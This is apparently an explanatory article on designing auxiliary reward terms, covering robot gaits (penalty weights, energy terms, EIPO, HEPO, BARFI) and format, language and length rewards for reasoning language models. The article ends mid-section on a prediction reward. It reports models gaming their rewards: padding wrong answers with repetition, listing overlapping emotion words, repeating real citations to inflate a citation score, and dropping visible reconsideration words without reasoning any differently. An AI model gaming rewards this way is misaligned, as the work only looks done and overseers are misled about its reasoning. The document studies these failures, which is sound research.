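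### Eighteen terms for one walk

Margolis and Agrawal trained a controller in simulation for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. A human operator commands its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Two task terms reward the robot for matching these commands. Each has the form $\exp(-\text{error}^2/\sigma)$, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows.

The operator also commands a style through eight numbers, such as the timing between the feet, the stepping frequency and the height of the body. Six auxiliary terms compare the robot's gait with the commanded style, and ten more apply to every gait. The table lists 15 of these 16 penalties with their weights, style terms first, and omits one that penalises unevenness across three successive actions.

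| What the term measures | Weight | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Force on a foot that should be in the air | 0.08 | Stepping out of rhythm |
| Speed of a foot that should be on the ground | 0.08 | Sliding during a step |
| Error in body height, squared | 0.2 | Crouching or standing tall without a command |
| Error in body pitch, squared | 0.1 | Walking with the nose up or down |
| Error in foot placement, squared | 0.2 | A stance that is too narrow or too wide |
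| Error in the height of a swinging foot, squared | 0.6 | Shuffling, or lifting the feet too high |
| Vertical speed of the body, squared | 0.0004 | Bobbing |
| Roll and pitch speed, squared | 0.00002 | Rocking |
| Foot slip, squared | 0.0008 | Skating |
| Collisions of a thigh or calf | 0.02 | Crawling, or knocking the legs against things |
| Joints beyond their limits | 0.2 | Jamming a joint against its stop |
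| Joint torque, squared | 0.00002 | Straining the motors |
| Joint speed, squared | 0.00002 | Flailing |
| Joint acceleration, squared | 0.000000005 | Jerking |
| Change from the previous action, squared | 0.002 | Trembling |

The reward penalises each motor's torque and speed, whose product is its mechanical power, but has no term for energy itself. The weights differ widely because the terms have different units. A body 10 cm from its commanded height receives a penalty of 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. A torque of 10 newton-metres on one joint receives the same penalty, 0.00002 × 10² = 0.002, although the torque term's weight is 10,000 times smaller.

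A reward term can also interfere with the task in ways that are easy to miss. For example, rewarding a constant distance between the left and right feet to control stance width would penalise a robot for obeying a command to turn quickly, because fast turns require the feet to move sideways relative to each other. Margolis and Agrawal instead calculate where each foot should land at the robot's current speed and rhythm, and penalise the distance from that point.

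### When standing still pays

Most of these penalties are close to zero for a robot that does not move. Suppose the task terms give 1 per step for walking straight ahead as commanded. A robot that stands still might get 0.3, because it matches the commanded turning rate of zero. If the penalties for walking add up to $P$ per step, walking earns $1 - P$, and standing still is better once $P$ exceeds 0.7. Early in training, a robot that stumbles about might get a task reward of 0.3 and penalties of 0.5. It then loses 0.2 per step, and it can stop the losses by falling over, which ends the episode.

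Margolis and Agrawal avoid this by multiplying:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} \exp(c \, r_{\text{aux}}),$$

where $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the negative sum of the penalties. The exponential lies between 0 and 1, so penalties can shrink the reward but never make it negative, and falling over early no longer pays. This works like a gate that opens gradually, because the auxiliary terms matter only in proportion to the task reward. It makes standing still less attractive but does not rule it out. With $c = 1$, walking earns $e^{-P}$, which drops below 0.3 once $P$ exceeds 1.2.

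The published reward needs some care to reuse. With the paper's value of $c = 0.02$, a 10 cm error in body height would lower the reward by only 0.004%. The formula was probably meant to divide by 0.02 instead of multiplying, in which case the same error would lower the reward by about 10%. The two contact terms also seem to have the wrong sign. As written, they penalise a foot for staying off the ground when it should be in the air.

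To see what the style terms contribute, Margolis and Agrawal trained a "gait-free" controller without them. On the flat ground used in training, the gait-free controller earned 96% of the maximum reward for matching the commanded velocity, compared with 95% for the controller with style terms when trotting and 88% when bounding. On simulated platforms up to 16 cm high, which neither controller had seen before, the trotting robot lasted for 88% of the ten-second episode on average and the gait-free one for 83%. Trotting also used less power than the gait-free controller at every speed tested, for example 24 watts compared with 35 at one metre per second.

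The trot's advantages would have been hard to predict from the velocity reward on flat ground, and other gaits suit other situations. The real robot crawled under a bar 22 cm above the ground when its operator lowered its body. The gait-free controller cannot do this because it settles on a single height. Margolis and Agrawal made the style a command so that the operator could choose among gaits after training, but they still had to set all the reward weights by hand.

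### Natural gaits from an energy penalty

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, replaced the long list of penalties with one for energy. For a target speed $v^*$, their reward at each step is

$$r = 20v^* - 20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - \alpha\, \tau^\top \dot q.$$

The first term is a bonus for staying upright. The next three penalise errors in forward speed, sideways movement and turning. The last is the mechanical power of the 12 motors (torque $\tau$ times joint speed $\dot q$), weighted by $\alpha = 0.04$.

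Each of three target speeds had its own policy, trained without example movements or a prescribed rhythm. The robot learned to walk at the lowest speed, trot at the middle speed, and bounce with all four feet leaving the ground at the highest. The gaits carried over to a real Unitree A1 robot, with the same order of footfalls as in simulation.

The formula also shows how large the penalty can be before standing still earns more reward than moving. A robot that stands still uses no mechanical power and gets $20v^* - 20v^* = 0$. One that moves at the target speed and uses $E$ joules per metre gets about $v^*(20 - \alpha E)$, so moving is better only while $\alpha$ is below $20/E$. The table applies this limit to the energy use Fu and colleagues measured in simulation, assuming their figures are in joules. The comparison controller plans its leg forces for a prescribed order of footfalls and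 does not directly minimise energy.

| Target speed (m/s) | Learned gait | Energy per metre | Energy per metre, comparison controller | Weight $\alpha$ at which standing still wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 0.22 |

The weight of 0.04 is well below all three limits. Even so, the robot first learned to avoid wasting energy by standing still, around epoch 500 of 15,000, and only later learned to walk forward.

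Without the energy term, every policy made the robot tap its feet at high frequency, which Fu and colleagues say could burn out a real robot's motors. With it, the robot also reduced its torques, foot slip, joint speeds and sudden changes of action, though the reward had no terms for foot slip or changes of action. A single penalty can therefore replace several others when the behaviours they discourage all waste energy.

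But the energy penalty did not produce natural gaits by itself. The robots trained on slightly uneven ground, and when Fu and colleagues made the ground perfectly flat, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. They also ended an episode whenever the body dropped below 28 cm or tilted too far, which partly serves the same purpose as the body height and pitch terms in the longer reward. When they trained one policy for all speeds with this reward, it learned only to walk and trot. To get all three gaits from one policy, they first had to train it to imitate the three separate policies.

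### Constraints in place of weights

Margolis and Agrawal name the trade-off between task performance and auxiliary terms as a problem for future work, and point to the constrained method of Chen and colleagues, called EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization). Let $J(\pi)$ be the task return of a policy $\pi$ and $H(\pi)$ its return from the auxiliary terms. The problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

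In EIPO, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ trains on the task reward alone. To enforce the constraint, the algorithm trains the main policy on $(1 + \alpha)\,r + h$ at each step, where $r$ is the task reward, $h$ is the auxiliary reward and $\alpha$ is now the multiplier. From time to time it updates the multiplier:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \alpha - \beta\,[J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})]\big).$$

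If the step size $\beta$ is 0.5, the main policy succeeds 30% of the time and the reference succeeds 50% of the time, the multiplier rises by 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. When the main policy succeeds more often than the reference, the multiplier falls, but never below 0. At 0, the task and auxiliary rewards count equally.

Chen and colleagues observed this in a small navigation task. The task reward was at the top of the map, and a corridor at the bottom contained randomly placed dots, which attracted an agent rewarded for novelty. The dots often distracted the agent when the novelty reward had a fixed weight. With EIPO, the multiplier fell for the first half-million steps, while the agent explored, and rose after it had found the task reward. Across 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65% chance of beating an agent trained on points alone, while an agent with a fixed weight on novelty had a 49% chance.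 EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating a schedule that steadily reduced the novelty reward. In some games the multiplier fell late in training, which no such schedule would allow.

For complex robots, a policy trained on the task reward alone often performs badly, so requiring another policy to match it is a weak constraint. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) call the auxiliary terms the heuristic and train the reference policy only on those terms. Their method, HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), collects half the trajectories with the reference policy and half with the policy being improved, then trains both on all of them.

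On 29 simulated tasks whose heuristic rewards experts had carefully tuned, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the heuristic alone. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone but no better than training on the heuristic alone. Adding the two rewards with a fixed weight did slightly worse than using the heuristic alone.

Lee and colleagues also tested HEPO on worse heuristics by asking 12 graduate students to quickly write reward functions for a simulated robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two students got the sign of the distance term wrong, so their functions rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and the benchmark's own heuristic scores 1, HEPO averaged 0.94 over the middle half of the runs, compared with 0.44 for training on the students' functions alone. HEPO did significantly better with 9 of the 12 functions.

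The constraint probably does not explain HEPO's success with the worst functions. If a backwards heuristic produces a reference policy that never opens the cabinet, then $J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0$ and every policy satisfies the constraint. The multiplier then does not rise, and HEPO trains on the plain sum of the two rewards. The comparison policy was trained without the task reward, so some of HEPO's advantage may come from adding it. Training a policy on the plain sum could settle this, but Lee and colleagues did not include one in their comparison on the students' functions.

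### Learning how far to trust a heuristic

Gupta and colleagues let the weights vary from state to state. Their method, BARFI, trains the policy on

$$r_\phi(s, a) = \phi_1(s, a) + \phi_2(s)\, r_{\text{task}}(s, a) + \phi_3(s)\, r_{\text{aux}}(s, a),$$

where $\phi_3(s)$ sets how far to trust the heuristic in state $s$, and $\phi_1$ is a reward that the method can invent for itself. MeRL adjusts its weights by looking one policy update ahead. BARFI instead lets the policy settle and then calculates how the settled policy would change if the weights changed.

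A robot with one adjustable quantity, its speed $v$, shows how. It gets a task reward of $-(v - 1)^2$ for moving at speed 1, and an effort penalty of $\phi v^2$. Training settles where the slope of the total reward is zero:

$$-2(v - 1) - 2\phi v = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{1}{1 + \phi}.$$

With $\phi = 1$ the robot moves at half the desired speed, with $\phi = 4$ at a fifth of it, and with a very large $\phi$ it hardly moves. Raising $\phi$ from 1 by a small amount $d$ changes the slope at $v = 0.5$ by $-2vd = -d$. Each unit of speed changes the slope by $-2 - 2\phi = -4$, so the speed must fall by $d/4$ to bring the slope back to zero. Near $v = 0.5$ the task reward rises by 1 per unit of speed, so raising $\phi$ by $d$ lowers the task reward by $d/4$. The method therefore lowers $\phi$.

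For a neural network with parameters $\theta$, the same steps give

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = -\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} \left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \phi},$$

where $\Delta$ is the policy update, which is zero once the policy has settled. The matrix in brackets is far too large to invert directly, so BARFI approximates its inverse with a series. It also favours rewards that work with a small discount factor. Otherwise it could simply ignore every heuristic, whereas a small discount factor favours rewards that give useful feedback straight away.

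Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with good and deliberately bad heuristics. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the heuristic rewards actions that match either a good policy or a very poor one. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the heuristic rewards either the right rocking motion or just high speed. The best score is 500 in CartPole and about 1 in MountainCar.

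| How the rewards are combined | CartPole, good heuristic | CartPole, bad heuristic | MountainCar, good heuristic | MountainCar, speed heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Plain sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Heuristic used as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI loses a little performance when the heuristic is good, but it avoids the collapse in performance that a bad heuristic causes. Potential-based shaping fails with the good CartPole heuristic because the potential depends on the action, so the usual guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't hold. An agent that earns the same bonus $b$ on two successive steps receives $\gamma b - b$, a small penalty for acting well.

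In a grid world that gave 100 points for reaching the goal and 50 for each visit to the centre, an agent could circle through the centre for points, and BARFI learned to penalise those visits. BARFI also coped with an excessive effort penalty in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Every method learned under a mild penalty, but when Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times as large, only the versions of BARFI made progress.

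BARFI evaluates the result by the task reward alone, which is a drawback for real robots. In the one-speed example, it would lower the effort penalty to zero. But that penalty may be there to protect the motors, and the task reward in a simulator doesn't measure wear. BARFI also wouldn't favour a trot over tapping feet if both matched the target speed equally well. EIPO and HEPO keep the auxiliary terms in the objective, so they can still favour the gentler of two equally successful gaits. But their constraint can be too strict. Margolis and Agrawal's trot matched the commanded velocity slightly less well on flat ground than the gait-free controller, so a constraint that used the gait-free controller as its reference would count against the trot, despite its better performance on platforms.

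Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, do without a designer's heuristic. A neural network with parameters $\eta$ assigns a reward between −1 and 1 to each state and action. The policy takes a step on the task reward plus this learned reward, moving from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and the reward network then takes a step along

$$\nabla_\eta J_{\text{task}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{task}} \; \nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

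As in MeRL, the gradient passes through the policy update, so the network learns to give more reward after an action if making that action more likely would raise the task return. However, the method uses the same trajectories for both updates, with no separate validation set.

Adding the learned reward to the task reward improved performance on all 15 Atari games, by more than 10% on nine of them. These gains are probably overstated, because Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 settings per game for their own method and reported the best, but left the comparison agent at its default settings. They also tested the method on five simulated walking and running tasks, without tuning it separately for each one. In these tasks, the agent received its accumulated task reward only every 20 steps, but the learned reward at every step. The learned reward helped on four tasks and hurt on the fifth,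 a four-legged robot called Ant. On three of the five tasks, a policy trained only on the learned reward did about as well as one that also received the task reward.

*Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the designer's auxiliary terms and trains a second system, the teacher, to adjust their weights as the robot's abilities change. The teacher gives more weight to the terms that would currently most improve the main objective. In simulation, this raised the success rate in navigating tight spaces by 2.35% over expert-designed rewards, and improved performance in driving over steep, rough ground by 122.62%. Training was 35% faster on the first task and three times as fast on the second. The experts' fixed weights evidently left much more room for improvement on rough ground.

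## Length, format and language terms in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Many are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns the task reward if its final answer is right or its code passes tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a model trained this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

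A reward for correct answers is underspecified, like a robot's reward for speed. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but the reward didn't penalize this when the answer was right. Its responses also grew much longer during training, although the reward had no length term. Developers therefore add terms for the format, language and length of the reasoning.

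### One advantage for each answer

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers (16 in DeepSeek's case), which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits the size of each update. In the version set out in *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and several universities, each token contributes

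$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, there is no further gain from raising a token's probability by more than 20%.

Suppose a group has four answers, and only A and C put their reasoning between two tags, as required. The table gives each answer's reward, followed by its advantage, under three reward rules.

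| Answer | Correct? | Tags? | Correctness only | Correctness plus tags | Correctness, only if tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1 (+1.00) | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (+1.73) |
| B | Yes | No | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (0.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| C | No | Yes | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (0.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D | No | No | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.58) |

When the reward depends only on correctness, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of +1 and incorrect answers get −1. If all four answers were correct, every reward would equal the mean, so the group would have no effect on the model.

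### Tags and the language of the reasoning

DeepSeek added the format reward to the correctness reward with equal weight. In the example, a correct answer without tags therefore gets the same total reward as a wrong answer with them. The tie is temporary because a model soon learns to write the tags. Once every answer in a group has them, the format reward cancels out of the advantages.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) makes the format a condition of the reward instead of giving a separate bonus for it. The model earns 1 if the correct answer appears between answer tags and 0 otherwise. The usual drawback of such a gate is that a model that rarely writes the tags would almost never earn a reward. A separate bonus teaches the model to use the tags even on questions it cannot solve.

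DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, also received a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}.$$

DeepSeek added the share of reasoning in the right language directly to the other rewards. A response with half its reasoning in the wrong language loses 0.5, so a correct answer of that kind still scores higher than an equally well-formatted wrong answer reasoned entirely in the right language.

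To measure the effect of the language term, DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the term, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, math results were comparable, and coding results were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may contribute to such losses, because it can turn a few foreign words in a sound solution into a large negative advantage, as it did with a tiny difference in length in Leng and colleagues' example.

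*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) studies models that call software tools in several languages. Only the values that the model fills in determine whether a call uses the right language, so the paper multiplies the reward on those tokens by 1.5 or 3. This improved training with GRPO but destabilised it with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), because PPO normalised the rewards over the whole batch.

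### Penalties near the length limit

Long reasoning takes computation, so developers set a maximum length and cut off any answer that reaches it. Penalizing every cut-off answer can discourage sound reasoning that ran too long. When *DAPO* excluded these answers from the update, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%.

They later added a penalty that starts shortly before the limit. For an answer $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, it is

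$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le 16{,}384, \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480, \\[6pt] -1 & \text{if } |y| > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

The task reward in this system is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer that ends exactly at the limit gets 0, still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer, so the penalty is too small to encourage giving up early.

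The final system also discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, so length is never the only difference between the rewards in a group. Adding the length penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%, a gain of about one problem out of 30.

GRPO itself can encourage long answers. It averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. *DAPO* found that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that this averaging failed to suppress them. Giving every token equal weight added only one point to the score but made the growth in length healthier.

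Other developers multiply reward terms instead of adding them. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small model with GRPO and multiplying the reward for its answer by penalties for bad formatting and repetition, as Margolis and Agrawal multiply a robot's task reward by penalties. The report's length term applies only when the answer is correct.

### A reward for longer wrong answers

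In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted the model to reason briefly when it has the answer and at greater length when it does not. They started with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on another model's examples of long reasoning. When the only reward was 1 for a correct answer, both models wrote longer and longer responses until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and training accuracy fell. Yeo and colleagues note that the developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 had also found response length unstable, and that others had responded by penalizing length and repetition.

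Their own reward depends on length along a cosine curve. An answer of $L$ tokens, with a maximum of $L_{\max}$, earns

$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for an answer of length zero and $r_L$ is the reward just before the length limit. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps these two values, contrary to the paper's definitions.) Correct and wrong answers have separate values of $r_0$ and $r_L$. In one set-up, the reward for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1 as the answer gets longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. An answer that hits the limit gets −10.

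| Length, as a share of the maximum | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under the limit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| At the limit | −10.00 | −10.00 |

This reward made length and training accuracy much more stable than the plain correctness reward, and it improved results on test problems. The values of $r_0$ and $r_L$ have a strong effect. When Yeo and colleagues let the reward for correct answers rise with length, from 0 to 10, responses grew very rapidly and the model became less able to stop before the length limit. Lower rewards for correct answers, relative to the penalty for wrong ones, also led to longer responses, which they interpret as learned risk aversion. With the values in the table, a very short answer has a positive expected reward only if the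 model is right more than 83% of the time. If a short correct answer earned 10 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%.

The numbers also show how a model can exploit this reward. Suppose it pads its response from a quarter of the maximum length to three quarters, without improving its chance $p$ of being right. It loses 0.71 if it is right and gains 7.07 if it is wrong, so padding pays when

$$7.07\,(1 - p) > 0.71\,p,$$

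which holds whenever $p$ is below about 91%. On a hard question, where $p$ is close to zero, the model gains almost the full 7.07.

### Repetition in place of reasoning

Yeo and colleagues found that, with enough training, the model padded its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively," less often; they used the frequency of this word as a rough measure of how often the model tried a different approach. The pressure to write more was greatest when training accuracy was low, as expected from the calculation above.

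One study added a penalty for repeated sequences of $N$ tokens. A program records every such sequence in the response, and when one occurs again, each token in the repeat receives a penalty $P$. With $N = 40$ and $P = -0.05$, copying an earlier passage of 100 tokens lowers the reward by 5, enough to cancel most of what the model could gain from padding. With the penalty, responses were shorter and results on test problems were better. A model could still avoid the penalty by rephrasing what it repeats, since the program only finds exact copies.

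The repetition penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole response. Yeo and colleagues could do this because they used PPO, which can give each token its own advantage. They also gave the penalty its own discount factor, which controls how far back from the repetition the penalty extends. The accuracies reported are on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

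| Discount factor, correctness | Discount factor, repetition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 |

Discounting the penalty helped on this test, but discounting the correctness reward to 0.99 left the model worse than before training. At that rate, a token 500 steps before the end receives less than 1% of the reward, so the early steps of a solution get almost no credit. The model then wrote "alternatively" more often because it dropped each approach that did not quickly lead to an answer. The count of this word fell in one failure and rose in another, so it is a poor target for a reward.

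*Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained with the cosine reward, reports that responses gradually grew longer and takes this as a sign of more thorough reasoning. This is weak evidence because the reward favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones, so the added length could also be padding.

### Terms in use in 2026

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews several newer length penalties that try to adapt to the problem. The Adaptive Length Penalty estimates a problem's difficulty from the share of sampled answers that are correct, and penalises length less on harder problems. Like the cosine reward, it leaves room for long reasoning on hard problems, but it gives the model no reason to pad a wrong answer because it only relaxes the penalty. DeCS, another method in the review, works on individual tokens. It looks for the shortest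 stretch of reasoning that reaches the correct answer and penalises only redundant tokens.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty meant to stop an open language model's version for ordinary instructions from thinking aloud in its responses. The penalty reduced the reward for correct responses in proportion to the number of words and phrases such as "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me think". Near the end of training on mathematics, the average response contained 0.6 of these, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The count per 1,000 characters was 0.21, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. This smaller proportional difference suggests that responses were also about a third as long with the penalty.

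DeepSeek had treated similar words as a sign of progress. R1-Zero used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. These words only mark reconsidering, so a model may stop writing them without reconsidering any less. More generally, penalising the content of a model's reasoning can teach it to stop showing that content.

Some recent reward designs penalize answers that are too short. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained models to write long answers supported by source material. In early runs that rewarded only factual accuracy, one 8-billion-parameter model's responses shrank sharply within a few steps, because writing fewer sentences was the safest way to avoid unsupported ones. The reward now applies a fixed penalty if a response lacks the tag that closes the reasoning or if the answer after that tag is too short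 to judge.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name the emotions in a video and rewards it for words that match the reference answer. This reward did not penalize synonyms, so the model learned to list many overlapping emotion words to increase its chance of a match. The paper compares three penalties for this behavior.

| Penalty | Score | Overlong answers? | Reward deteriorated in training? |
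|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | Yes | No |
| Mild | 68.05 | No | No |
| Medium | 67.79 | No | No |
| Strict | 67.60 | No | Yes |

The score is highest with no penalty, but the same score had encouraged the padding. Part of the drop in score under the penalties may therefore come from fewer lucky matches.

### Retiring a reward when it stops helping

All of these terms can lose their value during training. A format reward has little effect once the model always writes the tags, and the longer a reward stays on, the more time the model has to find a way to game it. DeepSeek's last stage of training lasted 1,700 steps, but it used a learned model of human preferences as a reward only in the final 400, because longer training on it led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, similarly explains the order of DeepSeek's stages by saying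 that adding preference rewards is feasible only after rule-based rewards have established the reasoning skills.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, let held-out performance set the schedule. Their model reads the facts of a Chinese court case and predicts the judgment. The task rewards, which match the measures used in the final evaluation, stay on throughout. Six auxiliary rewards take turns, with only one active at a time:

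- the required tags around the reasoning and the answer
- an answer in the required data format
- correctly formatted citations of statutes
- a formal and neutral style, as judged by another language model
- citations of statutes that really exist
- cited statutes that support the conclusion, again as judged by a language model

Every 100 steps, the system measures the model's score on held-out cases. Let $B_\tau$ be the best score since the current auxiliary reward began, as of evaluation $\tau$. Once there have been at least four further evaluations, the system retires the reward if

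$$B_\tau - B_{\tau - 4} < 0.0005.$$

It then restores the model to its best point during that reward's turn and activates the next reward. After the sixth reward's turn, training continues on the task rewards alone.

For example, suppose the score is 0.7700 when a reward begins and the next six evaluations give 0.7720, 0.7731, 0.7728, 0.7725, 0.7730 and 0.7719. The system keeps the reward at the fourth evaluation, because the best score so far is 0.0031 higher than at the start, and at the fifth, because it is 0.0011 higher than at the first evaluation. At the sixth, the best score has not risen since the second, so the system retires the reward and returns to the model from the second evaluation, discarding 400 steps.

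Hu and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from 2.7 million worked examples.

| Reinforcement learning | Average score on Chinese cases |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Task rewards only | 0.7684 |
| Task rewards and all six auxiliary rewards throughout | 0.7671 |
| One auxiliary reward at a time, without restoring the best model | 0.7718 |
| One auxiliary reward at a time, restoring the best model | 0.7786 |

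Keeping all six auxiliary rewards on throughout brought almost no benefit, while the schedule raised the score by 0.0119 over its level before reinforcement learning. More than half of the schedule's advantage over the run with all six rewards came from restoring the best model. Restoring it also gives the method repeated chances to select a good version, and can add up to 2,400 steps to a budget of 3,000. The comparison doesn't show how much plain GRPO would gain from the same selection and extra computation.

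The differences are also small compared with the variation between similar runs. Hu and colleagues trained a model without the worked examples, using the six rewards in five different orders. The final scores ranged from 0.6671 to 0.6735, a spread of 0.0064. All five were well above that model's starting score of 0.6406, so the order seems to matter little. The difference of 0.0013 between the task rewards alone and all six together could easily be chance.

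Their test of reward hacking gives clearer evidence. They used one auxiliary reward, the share of citations that refer to real statutes, and either left it on or applied the retirement rule to it.

| Measure | Before | Reward always on | Reward retired by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations that are real | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
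| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

When the reward stayed on, the model learned to repeat citations to the same real statutes. The reward is the share of citations that are real, so a response with two real citations and one invented one scores 0.67. Repeating the real ones until there are eleven raises the score to 0.92, even though the invented one remains. The retirement rule limited this behaviour. Repeating a citation does not improve the held-out score for applying the right statutes, so that score stopped rising and the rule ended the reward. Citations per response still rose by about a third. DeepSeek's language reward is similarly the share of words in the target language, so a model could in principle raise it by padding its reasoning with such words.

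The rule can't separate progress caused by an auxiliary reward from other progress made during that reward's turn. The task rewards are on at the same time, so a useless auxiliary reward could stay on because the task rewards are raising the held-out score, or a useful one could end early because progress from the task rewards has stalled. The rule also retires any reward whose benefits the held-out score doesn't measure. A developer who wants readable reasoning for its own sake would have to include readability in that score or leave the reward on, as DeepSeek did with its language reward.

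## An agent paid for predicting what it will see next

Reasoning models usually get some answers right, so the task reward still helps decide which answers training reinforces. An agent that needs dozens of steps to finish a task may fail every attempt in a group, and then only the auxiliary reward distinguishes the attempts. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that this can destroy an agent's ability to do the task even when the auxiliary reward is tiny.

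### A score for each prediction

Wang's main experiments used ALFWorld, the text-based simulation of household tasks. An attempt lasts up to 50 steps and earns 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, the agent also predicts a few facts about its next observation, such as its location and whether it will see any objects. A program compares the prediction with what the agent then observes and gives it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The added reward is

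$$r_{\text{pred}}(t) = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

This gives the agent feedback at every step of a long task. Because each reward is proportional to the change in $\Phi$, the rewards over a whole attempt add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which is never more than 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. An agent therefore cannot accumulate reward by going in circles, as the bicycle did. The reward could still change which policy is best, because $\Phi$ measures the agent's own predictions and so depends on its policy, which means the invariance theorem for potentials does not apply.

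The bound on the total also gives little protection, because the training method never uses the total. In Wang's software, each step is a separate training example with its own reward. An accurate prediction adds $\lambda\Phi_t$ to its own step's reward, while the matching deduction is taken from the next step's reward. The current step's own deduction, $-\lambda\Phi_{t-1}$, was fixed before the step began. Each step is therefore rewarded for accurate prediction, and the cancellation that makes potentials safe does not happen.

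### How the weight cancels

The failure happens because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group consists of four steps from four failed attempts at the same task, the task reward is 0 for all of them, so their rewards differ only in the prediction term.

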